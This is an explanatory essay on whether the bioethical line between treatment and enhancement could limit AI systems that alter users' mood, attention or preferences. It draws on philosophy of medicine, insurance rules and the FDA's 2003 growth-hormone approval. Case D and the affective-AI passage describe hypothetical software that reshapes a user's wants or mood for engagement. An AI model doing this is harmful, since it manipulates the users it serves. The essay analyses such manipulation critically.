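# Can the line between treatment and enhancement limit how AI changes people?

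## What the line is, and which AI systems it might govern

Doctors, insurers and sports officials commonly divide interventions in a person's body or mind into treatment and enhancement. Treatment, also called therapy, aims to cure, relieve or compensate for a disease, injury or disability. Enhancement aims to improve a person beyond what health requires. Bioethicists have argued about this boundary, called the treatment-enhancement line, since the 1980s, mostly over drugs, surgery and genes. They ask, for example, whether a short but healthy child should get growth hormone, or whether a healthy student may take stimulants before an exam.

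AI systems change people too. A chatbot can lift someone's mood, a study assistant can help someone concentrate, and a companion program may alter what its user cares about. The line between treatment and enhancement is an old rule that could be used to limit such systems, and it is attractive because almost nobody objects to healing the sick. Whether it suits AI depends on what the rule is meant to do and on how the AI changes the person.

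### Treatment, enhancement and prevention

A person with allergies who takes corticosteroids to breathe normally again is receiving treatment. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), which reserves the word "enhancement" for biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what is needed to restore or sustain health. Growth hormone can be either treatment or enhancement. In *Enhancement Uses of Medical Technology*, Juengst contrasts a child with an inborn hormone deficiency, for whom the injections are treatment, with a short child whose hormone levels are normal, for whom the same injections are enhancement.

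Prevention is hard to classify as treatment or enhancement. A vaccine gives a healthy person a resistance they did not have before, which sounds like enhancement. DRZE's *Enhancement*, a guide from the German reference centre for ethics in the life sciences, keeps vaccination inside medicine because prevention, like treatment, relates to disease. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) classes the COVID-19 vaccines as "therapeutic enhancements", a hybrid category, because they protect health through an immunity that normal humans lack. These classifications don't really contradict each other, since DRZE goes by the aim of the intervention and Erler and Müller go by the state it produces. If the aim decides, prevention belongs with treatment for most practical purposes, because it is meant to stop a disease before it starts.

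Defining enhancement by its aim also means that no technology is an enhancement in itself. Surgery that strengthens an ankle treats an injured cyclist and enhances a healthy one who wants to win races. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns that attempts to single out "enhancement technologies" for special oversight will fail, because developers can nearly always point to some therapeutic use. A rule could still distinguish between a technology's uses, though.

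The line between treatment and enhancement depends on a baseline, the state against which a change counts as restoration or improvement. Philosophers disagree about whether this baseline is the norm for the species, a cut-off in the population or the person's own earlier state.

### Four jobs for one line

The most ambitious use of the line is to separate what people may do from what they may not. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on biomedicine, allows an intervention to modify the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. In 2022, the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* defined a therapeutic intervention as one that aims to control symptoms, to slow or reverse a disease, or to cure it. It defined "disease" by accepted medical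 standards, such as the World Health Organization's classification. Article 13 would not allow editing a healthy adult's genes to sharpen their memory.

Insurers use the line more modestly, to decide what they owe patients. Germany's statutory health insurance does not pay for "lifestyle" medicines, including drugs for hair growth, weight loss and giving up smoking. But a patient diagnosed with severe tobacco dependence is entitled to a one-time supply of stop-smoking medicine as part of an evidence-based programme, according to *Erstattung von Arzneimitteln durch die Gesetzliche Krankenversicherung (GKV)* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The diagnosis can therefore determine who pays for the same pills. However, the German exclusions don't exactly match the treatment-enhancement line, because they also include drugs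 for erectile dysfunction, a recognised medical condition.

Regulators also use a version of the line to decide which products a maker must test before sale. EU medical device law applies when the manufacturer intends a product for a medical purpose, and it also covers a few listed types of product that have no medical purpose. *Ethical and legal considerations of mood enhancement technology*, a legal study from KU Leuven in Belgium, warns that if enhancement does not count as a medical purpose, the maker of a mood-changing product can avoid the law's obligations. A product for healthy users may then get a lighter check than one for patients, even though a given risk is harder to justify when the user has no illness to relieve.

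The line's last job is excuse, which means exempting patients from a ban. An athlete with a diagnosed condition can obtain a therapeutic use exemption, which allows them to use a prohibited substance or method, and some AI laws contain a medical exception that works in a similar way. The ban itself rests on other grounds, such as fairness in sport or protection from manipulation, so the line only has to identify the patients. Excuse is a much easier job than permission because the line doesn't have to provide the reason everyone else's use is wrong.

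A line can serve one of these purposes tolerably well and another badly. The philosopher Norman Daniels has defended normal functioning as a standard for deciding which care a society should pay for. But in *Negative and Positive Genetic Interventions* (1998), he called the line at best an imperfect guide to the services a society must provide, and thought it offered only some "warning flags" about what is permissible. Two years later, in *Normal Functioning and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction*, he assumed for the sake of argument that one can draw the line fairly clearly, and argued that even then it marks neither the limit of what medicine must do nor the limit of what anyone may do.

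Juengst reaches a similar view from professional ethics, arguing that the line limits what doctors must provide but not what they may provide. A surgeon may perform or refuse a cosmetic operation. If that is right, proving that an AI product enhances its users shows at most that nobody has to provide it or pay for it, and a ban would need a separate argument.

### How AI can change a person

Conversation is the most familiar way AI changes people. A user describes a worry, the program offers comfort, a suggestion or a new way of seeing the problem, and the user leaves feeling or thinking differently. Over months, these exchanges may form a habit of mind. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, which accompanied an expert discussion in January 2026, reports that 22 per cent of American adults and 13 per cent of those under 18 had used chatbots for mental health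 advice. The American Psychological Association (APA, 2025) warned in a health advisory that most general chatbots and wellness apps are not designed or intended to provide clinical feedback or treatment.

An AI system can also change people without addressing them, by selecting what they see. The ranking software behind a news or video feed picks a few items out of thousands, often by predicting which ones will hold the user's attention. The user's picture of the world, of other people and of what is worth wanting forms from those items. A feed could also respond to the user's mood if it had access to estimates from "affective AI", which the KU Leuven study describes as software that estimates emotion from signals such as heartbeat, tone of voice, word choice and gait. The feed could then choose material to suit or shift a mood the user never reported.

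Erler and Müller distinguish a mere tool from an enhancement in the full sense. A calculator does the multiplication for a person without changing their own ability at arithmetic. On this view, AI that takes over a mental task, such as drafting an essay or recommending an investment, improves the result but not the person. They use a wider term, "intellectual augmentation", for anything that improves decisions or mental performance, whether or not it alters the user's own functioning. They also discuss the worry that a person who hands over their reasoning for long enough will get worse at it. If so, the tool does change its user, but neither "treatment" nor "enhancement" describes a loss of ability through disuse.

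AI can change people most directly through brain-computer interfaces, which record neural activity with implanted electrodes or with sensors outside the skull and use AI software to interpret the recording. A "bi-directional" interface can also stimulate the brain electrically, and the software can adjust the stimulation in response to the recording. Some related devices are less invasive. Erler and Müller compare a device that sharpens a user's focus by stimulating the brain with another that only sounds an alert when attention drifts, and they count both as augmentation. A technique can cross the line between treatment and enhancement in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research in which scientists first tested whether non-invasive stimulation made healthy people more creative, and later used the technique as therapy.

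Brain stimulation is the only one of these four routes that fits the standard definition of enhancement, which covers only biomedical interventions. DRZE points out that if the question is how far people should go in optimising themselves, there is no reason to consider medical techniques and leave out education, meditation and coffee. A definition that wide would cover chatbots and feeds, but also teachers, novels and good friends, all of which improve healthy people without needing anyone's permission. Anyone who wants to restrict enhancement by AI conversation therefore has to explain what is special about the AI.

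### Four cases and one question

In Case A, two people use the same chatbot. One has diagnosed depression, and the other is in an ordinary low mood after a bad month. They type much the same things late at night, get much the same replies, and both feel better. The chatbot seems to treat the depressed user, whatever its maker intended. It enhances the other user if enhancement means any improvement beyond what health requires. It does not if enhancement means raising mood above normal levels, which is the usual definition in the literature that the KU Leuven study surveys, because that user has only returned to their usual mood.

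People also disagree about which fact should determine whether an AI system is labelled treatment or enhancement. Since 2025, Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, has covered prescription-only software that delivers behavioural therapy for specific conditions, according to *Understanding Digital Mental Health Treatments*, a guide from the Medicare claims processor Noridian. The patient must have a mental health diagnosis, though the billing clinician need not have made it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists in fields such as medical ethics and AI regulation, examined more than 100 policy documents, and concluded that responsible design of a chatbot for mental well-being depends on the specific benefits it guarantees. Medicare's test depends partly on the user's condition, while the design test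 starts from the benefits the maker promises, so the two can give different answers about a general chatbot that promises no specific benefit but is used by someone who is ill.

Case B concerns thinking rather than mood. Two students, one with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and one without, use the same study assistant, which breaks reading into short blocks, sends reminders and writes summaries. The reminders may compensate for a disability in the student with ADHD, while for the other student they are a convenience that happens to raise marks. Both sit the same exam. For either student, the summaries may be a mere tool in Erler and Müller's sense. Payment rules again offer a rough way to sort such cases. CMS, the US Medicare agency, extended payment from January 2026 to authorised software that provides therapy for ADHD alongside clinician-supervised care (*Medicare Physician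 Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary*, 2025). An ordinary study assistant would not qualify, even for the student with ADHD, because the software also needs the right classification.

In case C, a patient has a brain implant for severe depression, and its software can raise mood by adjusting the stimulation. It brings the patient from despair to something like ordinary spirits. It could then raise the patient's mood further, to cheerfulness and perhaps to a contentment that few people reach. In cases A and B the line separates two users, but here it separates levels of mood in one patient, and someone has to decide where it falls. *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, described the difficulty long before such software was a practical concern: mental health shades into peace of mind, then into contentment, then into happiness.

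In Case D, a companion program talks every day with a healthy adult who, at the start, wants to see more of their friends and take up the cello. A year later the user wants neither and would rather spend the evening with the program. Nothing forced the change, and the user does not regret it. This is a preference change, a lasting difference in what a person wants rather than in how they try to get it. The company may have aimed for it, or it may be a by-product of software that keeps people talking. The user was not ill, so the program did not treat them. It is hard to say whether it improved them without first deciding which set of wants is better, and a medical examination cannot settle that.

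The question is whether the line between treatment and enhancement can serve as a rule for limiting AI systems that alter a person's thinking, mood or preferences. A usable rule has to sort cases reliably. Two competent assessors with the same facts should put a case on the same side, and a company should not be able to move its product across the line by rewording the advertisement. The rule also has to sort cases for a reason that matters. A rule that allowed mood-lifting chatbots only to people born in even-numbered years would be reliable but arbitrary. "Allow only what is good for people" is based on a reason that matters, but it is too vague to apply reliably.

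The President's Council on Bioethics thought the line between treatment and enhancement was a useful starting point for discussion but inadequate for settling it, partly because long arguments over whether something counts as enhancement distract from the question of which uses are good. This objection is about moral judgement, so it matters most when the line is used to decide what to permit. A rougher distinction can be enough for an insurer or a device regulator, provided they can apply it consistently.

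## What counts as normal, and whether the line can be drawn

Calling an intervention a treatment implies that something was wrong with the patient. Philosophers of medicine disagree about how to determine whether something is wrong. Some use only biological criteria, some also require harm, and others think that society decides.

### Disease as a shortfall in function

The best-known biological account comes from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, whose *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977) defines health as the absence of disease. To define disease, Boorse first picks a reference class, the group with which to compare a person. He uses an age group of one sex of a species, such as girls aged seven to nine. Within that group, the normal function of a body part is whatever it typically contributes to the individual's survival and reproduction. The heart's function is to pump blood, not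 to make a thumping sound, because only the pumping keeps people alive. A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform its normal functions when needed, with at least the efficiency typical of the group. A disease is an internal state that pushes one or more of these abilities below the typical level.

This explains some puzzling ways that doctors classify conditions. They call haemophilia a disease because human blood typically clots, but not the inability to regrow a lost leg, since people typically can't do that. Being short can spoil a person's life more than a mild allergy does, yet only the allergy counts as a disease. Boorse concluded that deciding whether a condition is a disease takes no value judgement, and that whether to treat it is a separate question.

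Two choices in the account are less factual than they look. The first is the cut-off for "typical", which Boorse conceded people can only choose by convention. He thought this rarely mattered, because most diseases cause deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. The second is the reference class, the group a person is compared with. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argued that Boorse cannot choose this group without making value judgements. For example, a heavy drinker's liver may look typical when compared only with the livers of other heavy drinkers. Ruling out that comparison requires a reason, and "drinking is bad for livers" already assumes an idea of health.

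Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, replied that Kingma's arguments do not undermine theories of this kind. But *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) gives a clinical example in which doctors diagnosing low bone density in children adjust the comparison group according to what they already know about health and disease. So at least some norms used in practice already depend on a view about who is healthy, whether or not a perfect theory would.

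### What it takes to classify a mental state

Boorse left mental health out of his 1977 argument because the subject was too controversial, although he accepted that any legitimate idea of mental health would have to work like the physical one. Two years earlier, in a passage quoted in Jensen's *What a Theory of Mental Health Should Be*, he had called it "an open question" whether applying the health vocabulary to mental conditions was at all justified. To classify a low mood on Boorse's account, someone would have to say what moods contribute to survival and reproduction, how well the mechanism behind them usually works at the person's age, and how far this person falls short. Nobody can establish these things nearly as precisely as a test can measure a hormone.

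Jerome Wakefield, an American scholar of psychiatry and social work, proposed in 1992 that a disorder is a "harmful dysfunction", in which an internal mechanism fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do and the failure harms the person by the standards of their culture. Hausman (2014), who thinks Boorse's theory is close to the truth, sees a somewhat different version of it in Wakefield's. DSM-5, the manual American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, also defines mental disorder in a way that resembles Wakefield's definition. However, Amoretti and Lalumera (2019) point out that DSM-5 treats distress or disability as usual but not necessary, so a person could in principle have a mental disorder that does no harm.

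Discouragement may be how a healthy mood system responds to a run of bad luck. If so, the chatbot user in Case A who feels low after a bad month suffers harm without dysfunction, and Wakefield would find no disorder. The depressed user has both harm and dysfunction, assuming that depression is a malfunction of the mood system and not an extreme of its normal range.

Lilienfeld and Marino (1995) disputed that kind of assumption. They argued that many conditions everyone counts as disorders are evolutionarily adaptive reactions. They also pointed out that natural selection nearly always leaves wide variation between people, which makes it hard to name one designed response that a patient lacks. Finally, they objected that many mental functions are by-products of evolution rather than adaptations. Reading is a plausible example, since writing is only a few thousand years old. Before calling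 a study assistant for dyslexic students "treatment", an assessor would have to trace the reading difficulty to some older mechanism, perhaps the one that separates speech sounds.

Social-norm accounts require none of this work, because they hold that a condition is a disease because a society, or its medical profession, regards it as one. The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt, whom Boorse quotes at length, held that disease depends on judgements about suffering, the goals proper to humans and even their proper appearance. An assessor under these accounts can classify a mental state just by looking up the current judgement in a diagnostic manual.

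A social-norm account that counts whatever the diagnostic manual lists as a disorder is easy to apply and reliable only until the manual changes. American psychiatrists listed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973. On this account, it was a disorder until they removed it, but most people would now say that the psychiatrists had been wrong, which requires a standard outside their opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also observes that it is not hard to coin a new malady to justify an intervention that people already want, and the maker of a mood app would have an obvious commercial interest in doing so.

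### Johnny and Billy

Height is simpler than mood because anyone can measure it, but the line between treatment and enhancement is still hard to draw. Philosophers, Daniels among them, have long debated the case of two 11-year-old boys, Johnny and Billy. A brain tumour has left Johnny with too little growth hormone, and his parents are of average height. Billy makes a normal amount of the hormone, but his parents are very short. Without hormone injections, each boy will probably reach about 160 centimetres (5 feet 3 inches).

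Boorse describes a similar pair of adults, neither of whom can lift a heavy weight. One is not very strong, and the other is a strong man weakened by Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little hormone. The two may be equally disadvantaged, but only the second has an organ that works below the typical level. By the same reasoning, Johnny has a disease and Billy does not. Wakefield's definition leads to the same answer, since both boys may suffer the same harm but only Johnny has a dysfunction. Under a social-norm account, Billy's status depends on what the medical authorities decide, and in 2003 the American authorities ruled on children like him.

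At an advisory meeting of the US drug regulator, the FDA (2003), the paediatrician Raymond Hintz presented the case for treatment on behalf of the drug company Eli Lilly. Hintz put the average height of men entering adulthood at 5 feet 9 inches. The accepted lower limit of normal was two standard deviations below that, at 5 feet 3 inches. A standard deviation measures how widely a trait varies around its average, and here it is about 3 inches. About 2.3 per cent of people fall below the limit, and Johnny and Billy are expected to be right at it as adults.

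The FDA approved Lilly's growth hormone, Humatrope, for "idiopathic short stature", meaning shortness with no known cause, on 25 July 2003, according to The Pink Sheet's *Humatrope for short stature* (2003). The approval covered children more than 2.25 standard deviations below the average height for their age and sex, which is slightly stricter than the usual cut-off for normal height. On a bell curve, these are the shortest 1.2 per cent of children. They must also be growing too slowly to reach a normal adult height. For a grown man, the cut-off is about 5 feet 2¼ inches. Billy would probably just miss it, while Johnny qualifies under a separate approved use for his deficiency, which has no height cut-off.

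A cut-off of 2.25 standard deviations below the mean height makes the shortest 1.2 per cent of children eligible by definition. If all American children grew four inches taller and doctors redrew the growth charts, the shortest 1.2 per cent would still qualify, because the cut-off depends on how a child's height compares with other children's. Moving it to 2 standard deviations would nearly double the number of eligible children without any new medical fact.

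FDA officials didn't describe the approval as a change in what counts as disease. The agency's endocrinology chief, David Orloff, insisted, "This is not cosmetic use" (the Los Angeles Times' *FDA OKs Growth Hormone for Short Kids*). Yet six weeks earlier he had asked the advisory meeting what would follow if people took approval to mean treating "short normal children". The FDA's commissioner, Mark McClellan, said that the agency had made no fundamental judgements, "philosophical or otherwise", about short stature, and had asked only whether the drug was safe and effective for its intended use (The Pink Sheet's *Commissioner McClellan sizes up Humatrope* (2003)). That is a coherent way to approve a drug, but it doesn't settle where treatment ends and enhancement begins. The Medical Letter, a bulletin for prescribers, called the children "normal" in its headline, *Growth Hormone for Normal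 Short Children*. The Merck Manuals still call this use controversial, partly because not everyone thinks that being short is a disease.

Lilly's side had a fair point, though, because Billy is "normal" only as far as current tests can show. Hintz told the meeting that the cause was undefined in most of these children, but that doctors had traced some cases to genetic faults in hormone signalling or to growth plates that respond abnormally. Lilly now lists SHOX deficiency, a genetic cause of shortness, as a separate reason for treatment. A child with that fault could therefore move from "no known cause" to a specific diagnosis once a laboratory tested the gene, even though the child's height had not changed. Whether assessors find a dysfunction depends on how much they can detect, which is much less for mood and attention.

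### Vaccines, lasers and wheelchairs

Some interventions, such as vaccines, seem to belong on both sides of the line. Here it helps to distinguish, as Boorse does, between being healthy and having something that tends to keep one healthy. A person born with a mutation that made them immune to the common cold would be ill less often, but lacking the mutation is not a disease. A vaccine likewise protects health without repairing anything.

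Counting prevention as treatment explains why doctors give vaccines, but it complicates any rule against raising people above normal function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one solution, which is to ask whether the intervention addresses a diagnosable disease or risk. On this view, a genetic "vaccine" against predictable muscle damage would be acceptable even if it made the muscle tougher than normal, while strengthening a muscle at no such risk would be enhancement. Without that condition, the maker of a program that keeps healthy people cheerful could say that it prevents depression, since nearly everyone has some risk of it.

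Laser eye surgery to correct short sight can leave a patient with 20/15 vision, which means they can read at 20 feet what a standard eye can read only at 15. The whole operation counts as treatment if we judge it by its aim, but if we judge it by its result, it was treatment up to 20/20 and enhancement after that. The distinction makes little practical difference to eye surgeons, who can't take back the extra sharpness. It matters more in Case C, where the software in the brain implant can raise the patient's mood a step at a time and someone can stop the increase at any step.

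Hofmann (2017), in *Limits to human enhancement*, mentions the opposite problem. In weight-loss surgery for type 2 diabetes, to treat a disease elsewhere in the body, the surgeon alters organs that work well. Aids for disabled people can also exceed normal ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether designers should make powered wheelchairs slow down at the distance where walkers would tire. That would be silly, and so would switching off the reminders of the student with ADHD in Case B as soon as they worked better than an average memory. One act can be both treatment and enhancement, so a rule that requires exactly one label also needs a tie-breaker, and the aim of the act is the obvious candidate.

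### If everything is a matter of degree

A more general objection is that there is no natural boundary for the line to follow. In *On normative judgments and ethics*, a critique of an article that relied on the line, Arandjelović (2016) points out that people vary in height, strength, memory and almost everything else, as the theory of natural selection predicts. Whichever part of that range people call normal is "in principle arbitrary". Even if everyone agreed on a lower limit, it would be unclear whether treatment should stop at the bottom, middle or top of the normal range. It is also hard to see why the same small gain should be treatment for someone just under the limit and enhancement for someone just over it.

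Attention is a good example, because there is no obvious gap between people who concentrate badly and people who have ADHD. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu, 2014) reviews research on methylphenidate, the ADHD drug sold as Ritalin, and reports some evidence that it significantly improves cognitive control only in the participants who perform worst on a placebo. If that is right, the benefit depends on how well a person performs without the drug, which a yes-or-no diagnosis captures only roughly.

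The usual reply is that a boundary can exist without being sharp. People become adults gradually, but a toddler is plainly not an adult, and the law picks a birthday because it needs a date. A cut-off on a smooth scale is not always arbitrary either. Boorse cites a medical textbook that put the upper limit of normal diastolic blood pressure at 95, and notes that such a limit may reflect higher rates of illness and death above it. Hofmann also summarises a reply by the philosopher Erik Malmqvist that people can specify the avoidance of disease more exactly than improvement. For example, doctors know what it would take to remove the cause of Tay-Sachs, a fatal inherited disease, but nobody knows what it would take to raise intelligence.

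Boorse's work also suggests where treatment should stop. Below the norm, all therapies have the same goal, which is typical function. Above it, the goals diverge, because nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter that their body allows. Someone has to choose between them, and no medical fact settles that choice. Typical function is therefore a natural stopping point, although this alone doesn't make it wrong to go further.

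These replies save the distinction, but they don't settle every case. Any two competent assessors will separate severe depression from mild disappointment, but many people are near the boundary. For height, almost as many children fall within the quarter of a standard deviation above the 2003 cut-off as fall below it. A product with millions of users will have many near the boundary too. A fixed cut-off can make assessors agree about them, but it doesn't explain why one user may have something that a nearly identical user may not. Maslen and colleagues argue that any line marking where enhancement begins involves a value judgement, which is hard to deny near the boundary.

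### Three baselines and four users

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure a change against. One baseline is the species norm, meaning how a mechanism typically works in people of the same age and sex. Another is a population cut-off, which depends only on where the person's score ranks. The FDA used this approach for height. The third is the person's own earlier state.

It matters which earlier state is used as the baseline. Maslen and colleagues measure enhancement from the person's level just before the intervention, so every successful treatment is also an enhancement. This is the welfarist account, which deliberately drops the line between treatment and enhancement. Anyone who wants to keep the line has to measure from the person's state before the trouble began.

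The three baselines give different labels to the chatbot users in Case A and the students in Case B, assuming that the system helps all four:

| User | Species norm | Population cut-off | Own earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: diagnosed depression | Treatment, if depression is a dysfunction | Treatment while symptoms score past the cut-off | Treatment, if the person was once well |
| A: low after a bad month | Enhancement, because the mood system is working normally | Depends on the score that week | Treatment, because usual mood returns |
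| B: student with ADHD | Treatment, if ADHD is a dysfunction | Depends on the attention score | Enhancement, because attention was never better |
| B: student without ADHD | Enhancement | Treatment, if the score is low enough | Enhancement, unless concentration has declined |

The last column, which compares people with their own past, gives the strangest results. ADHD begins in childhood, so the student who has it may never have concentrated any better and may have no earlier ability to restore. By this standard, the student receives enhancement even though they have a diagnosis, while the chatbot user, who was never ill, receives treatment. Boorse objected on similar grounds to defining health by a person's own potential, since someone born blind could develop every capacity they have and still not see.

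The species norm has the opposite weakness. If a brilliant mathematician has a head injury and ends up with an average memory, there is nothing to repair by that standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the normal-function view that combines the two baselines. On that view, medicine returns people to the typical range and, within it, to the level they were born to reach. This helps the mathematician only if their old memory was within the typical range. Sports officials face a similar problem with athletes, whose ordinary condition is far from average.

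Age makes the choice of baseline even harder. A 70-year-old whose recall has slowed may have a typical memory for that age but a much worse one than at 40. A memory aid would then be enhancement relative to the species norm for 70-year-olds, but treatment relative to the person's own past. Arandjelović similarly asks whether hormone replacement after the menopause becomes enhancement if what is normal shifts with age. Boorse admitted he was puzzled that doctors do not always treat old age as a life stage with its own norms.

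A norm can also move because the whole population changes. Boorse noticed that polluted air can irritate everyone's lungs until irritated lungs are typical. He amended his definition so that a limit on function caused by the environment counts as disease even when everybody has it. Suppose that video feeds made a whole generation worse at concentrating. Compared with others their age, almost none of them would be below normal, so a program that restored their concentration would count as enhancement. To call it treatment, an assessor would need either something like Boorse's amendment that also covered minds, or a record of how well people concentrated before the feeds.

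## Whether the line marks a moral difference

Even if assessors agreed on one baseline and could put every user of an AI system on one side of the line or the other, they would still need a reason to treat the two groups differently. Most people feel that there is one. *Moral Permissibility and Desert in the Therapy-Enhancement Distinction* (Gurcan, 2025) cites an American survey in which 72 per cent of respondents accepted gene editing to treat a serious disease, while 80 per cent thought using it to raise intelligence would take the technology too far. In another study, Canadians and Americans were more comfortable with raising people's thinking, mood or social abilities up to the norm than above it.

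These feelings are weak evidence for a moral boundary. Experiments from 2023, which Gurcan also discusses, suggest that the felt difference can shrink once people have guaranteed access to a technology or come to see it as normal. The value of health also doesn't make it wrong to improve on health, because people have good reason to care about other things too, such as friendship, ambition and justice. Anyone who argues that the line matters morally has to explain what is wrong with enhancement or special about treatment. Philosophers have appealed to people's needs, their character, fairness and risk.

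### Need

Daniels starts from opportunity, an idea he took from the political philosopher John Rawls. In a just society, each person has a fair share of the careers and plans of life that are open to people with similar talents. The argument then runs:

1. Society owes its members protection of their fair share of opportunity.
2. Disease and disability reduce that share, because they impair normal functioning.
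3. Treatment gives back what disease took away, while enhancement only satisfies a wish for more.
4. So society owes people treatment, but it generally doesn't owe them enhancement.

Severe depression can prevent someone who has the talent for work, study and family life from pursuing them. A person of ordinary cheerfulness who wants to be more cheerful already has the full range of options. Daniels's standard of normal functioning rests on this difference, and *Enhancement Uses of Medical Technology* calls the version he wrote with the psychiatrist James Sabin the most developed.

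The third premise is the weakest, and the philosopher Alexandre Erler attacked it in 2017. He accepts the line as a conceptual tool and shares some of its defenders' ethical principles, but denies that enhancements serve only preferences or expensive tastes. He argued that some meet medical needs, drawing on preventive medicine and medical technology. Erler and Müller (2021) give examples of this overlap between treatment and enhancement in *The Ethics of Biomedical Military Research*. Some brain implants let paralysed patients control a computer by thought alone, which restores an ordinary ability by adding one that no healthy person has. The anthrax vaccine that the US military gave its personnel from 1998 to 2008 is another example.

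*Treating the Enhancement Debate* (Roberts, 2014) adapts another example from the philosopher Allen Buchanan. People who live near Chernobyl may have a normal tolerance for radiation, but that won't keep them healthy there. If a drug could raise their tolerance above the human norm, their need for it would be as serious as most patients' need for treatment. Some treatments, such as a cream for a mild rash, meet trivial needs, and few people would choose that cream over a large improvement in their memory.

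Defenders could redraw the line so that "treatment" covers anything that cures, prevents or compensates for disease. The implant, the vaccine and the radiation drug would then all count as treatment. Erler considered ways of reformulating the distinction and concluded that none fully succeeds. One drawback of this version is that an assessor has to work out whether an intervention meets a medical need before labelling it, so the label adds no information.

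A better reply, which Gurcan quotes from Malmqvist, is that curing and preventing illness is more likely than enhancement to help people live well. That seems right for now, and it is enough to justify relying on the line for an insurer with a limited budget and millions of claims. Erler also accepts that the line has some moral force, but he rejects a general presumption against enhancement, which he calls "treatment fetishism".

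The argument has another weak point, because ill health isn't the only thing that limits people's opportunities. Billy, the short boy with normal hormones, will face the same prejudice as Johnny. In Case B, the student without ADHD may have gone to a bad school and be further behind than the student with a diagnosis. A defender can answer that those disadvantages should be addressed through schools, wages and discrimination law, while medicine treats disease. This is a sensible way to divide public budgets, but a study assistant belongs to education at least as much as to medicine. A society that owes the second student a better education might therefore owe them the assistant too.

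### Mastery and giftedness

The political philosopher Michael Sandel thought that appeals to autonomy, fairness and rights do not explain what really troubles people about enhancement. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) traced this unease to a "drive to mastery", a wish to remake human nature to suit our purposes. According to The New York Sun's *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement*, the essay grew out of a paper for the President's Council on Bioethics, on which Sandel sat from 2001 to 2006.

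Sandel argues that talents are partly gifts, since nobody fully earns the abilities they were born with. Knowing this keeps successful people humble, spares people from answering for all their traits, and gives the lucky a reason to share with the unlucky. Sandel compares this to insurance, in which people pool their risks because they don't know who will fall ill. If everyone could foresee their medical future, those expecting good health would leave the pool. Likewise, if people could choose their talents, the successful would see themselves as self-made and feel that they owed others less. Enhancement therefore weakens a valuable sense that talents are gifts. Sandel argues that healing does not, because it lets a person's natural capacities flourish instead of overriding them.

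In *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?* (2006), the philosopher Frances Kamm replied to Sandel. She distinguished whether a desire for mastery motivates enhancement from whether such a desire could make enhancement impermissible. Sandel's argument supports a prohibition only if both are true, and both are doubtful. The healthy user in Case A wants to stop feeling low and probably has no desire to master human nature. And a bad motive doesn't usually make an act wrong. A surgeon who operates to become famous may still be right to operate. Kamm also examined the attitudes to nature that Sandel thinks treatment and enhancement express. These attitudes are hard to tell apart, since the eradication of smallpox was a complete victory over nature and hardly anyone regrets it as hubris.

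Sandel can answer that the essay's deepest objection is to the disposition that enhancement "expresses and promotes", not to any single act. A society of habitual self-improvers could be a worse place to live even if none of them did anything wrong. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't match the line between treatment and enhancement. Sandel applies the same criticism to parents who drive their children through tutoring and competitive sport without biotechnology, and says that the moral difference between this and biotechnological enhancement is smaller than it seems. By the same reasoning, a modest enhancement that someone sought without any urge to control everything would be fairly innocent. Sandel also didn't turn the worry into a legal rule. Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), a favorable review of Sandel's later book of the same name, points out that the book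 doesn't explicitly advocate a ban.

### Passive subjects and fitting feelings

Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council, raised an objection that bears more directly on mood and thinking. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argued that people learn through "speech and deeds" that they can understand, whereas a biomedical enhancement works on someone who is passive and only feels its effects. On this view, the improvement is not really the person's own. A common reply, which the encyclopedia credits to Kamm, is that someone who chooses an enhancement after careful reflection has not been passive.

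Kass's test depends on how an intervention works, not on whether the user is ill. The chatbot in Case A works entirely through language, so it passes even though its user is healthy. The brain implant in Case C changes mood by electrical stimulation, so it fails even though it relieves a patient's severe depression. A rule based on this test would forbid the implant and permit the chatbot, which is nearly the opposite of a rule based on the line between treatment and enhancement.

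The Council also thought that painful feelings can be the right ones to have. People learn from shame, guilt and bad memories to avoid or resist what caused them, and the Council wrote in its report, "If one cannot grieve, one has not truly loved." On this view, the healthy user in Case A may have something to learn about their month from their low mood, and a chatbot that removes it too quickly does them a disservice.

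Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, reply that it is very unlikely that everyone already feels the right amount of guilt, shame or sadness. Some people suffer over nothing and others feel almost no remorse. If the right amount matters, that is a reason to reduce these feelings in some people and increase them in others. The Council could respond that a feeling is fitting only when it responds to events, and that a mood someone sets directly does not. This objection identifies a real harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that a "pro-social" enhancement that left people less reflective or easier to manipulate would clearly compromise their authenticity. But treatments can do this kind of harm too. An antidepressant that left a patient unable to grieve at a funeral would have the same fault.

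### Fairness and social pressure

Critics who consider enhancement unfair argue that it gives its users an advantage over everyone else, who must then enhance themselves or fall behind. They say treatment has neither effect because it only brings people up to the level others already have. They usually add that the rich will get the advantage first.

Sandel, though a critic of enhancement, finds the fairness objection unconvincing. Some athletes have always had better genes than others, and spectators don't call the races unfair. If an enhancement were safe and available to everyone, the differences it produced would be no less fair than natural ones. Governments can address unequal access with money. Sandel suggests that they could subsidise height enhancement for the poor and use a tax on buyers to compensate people who become relatively shorter.

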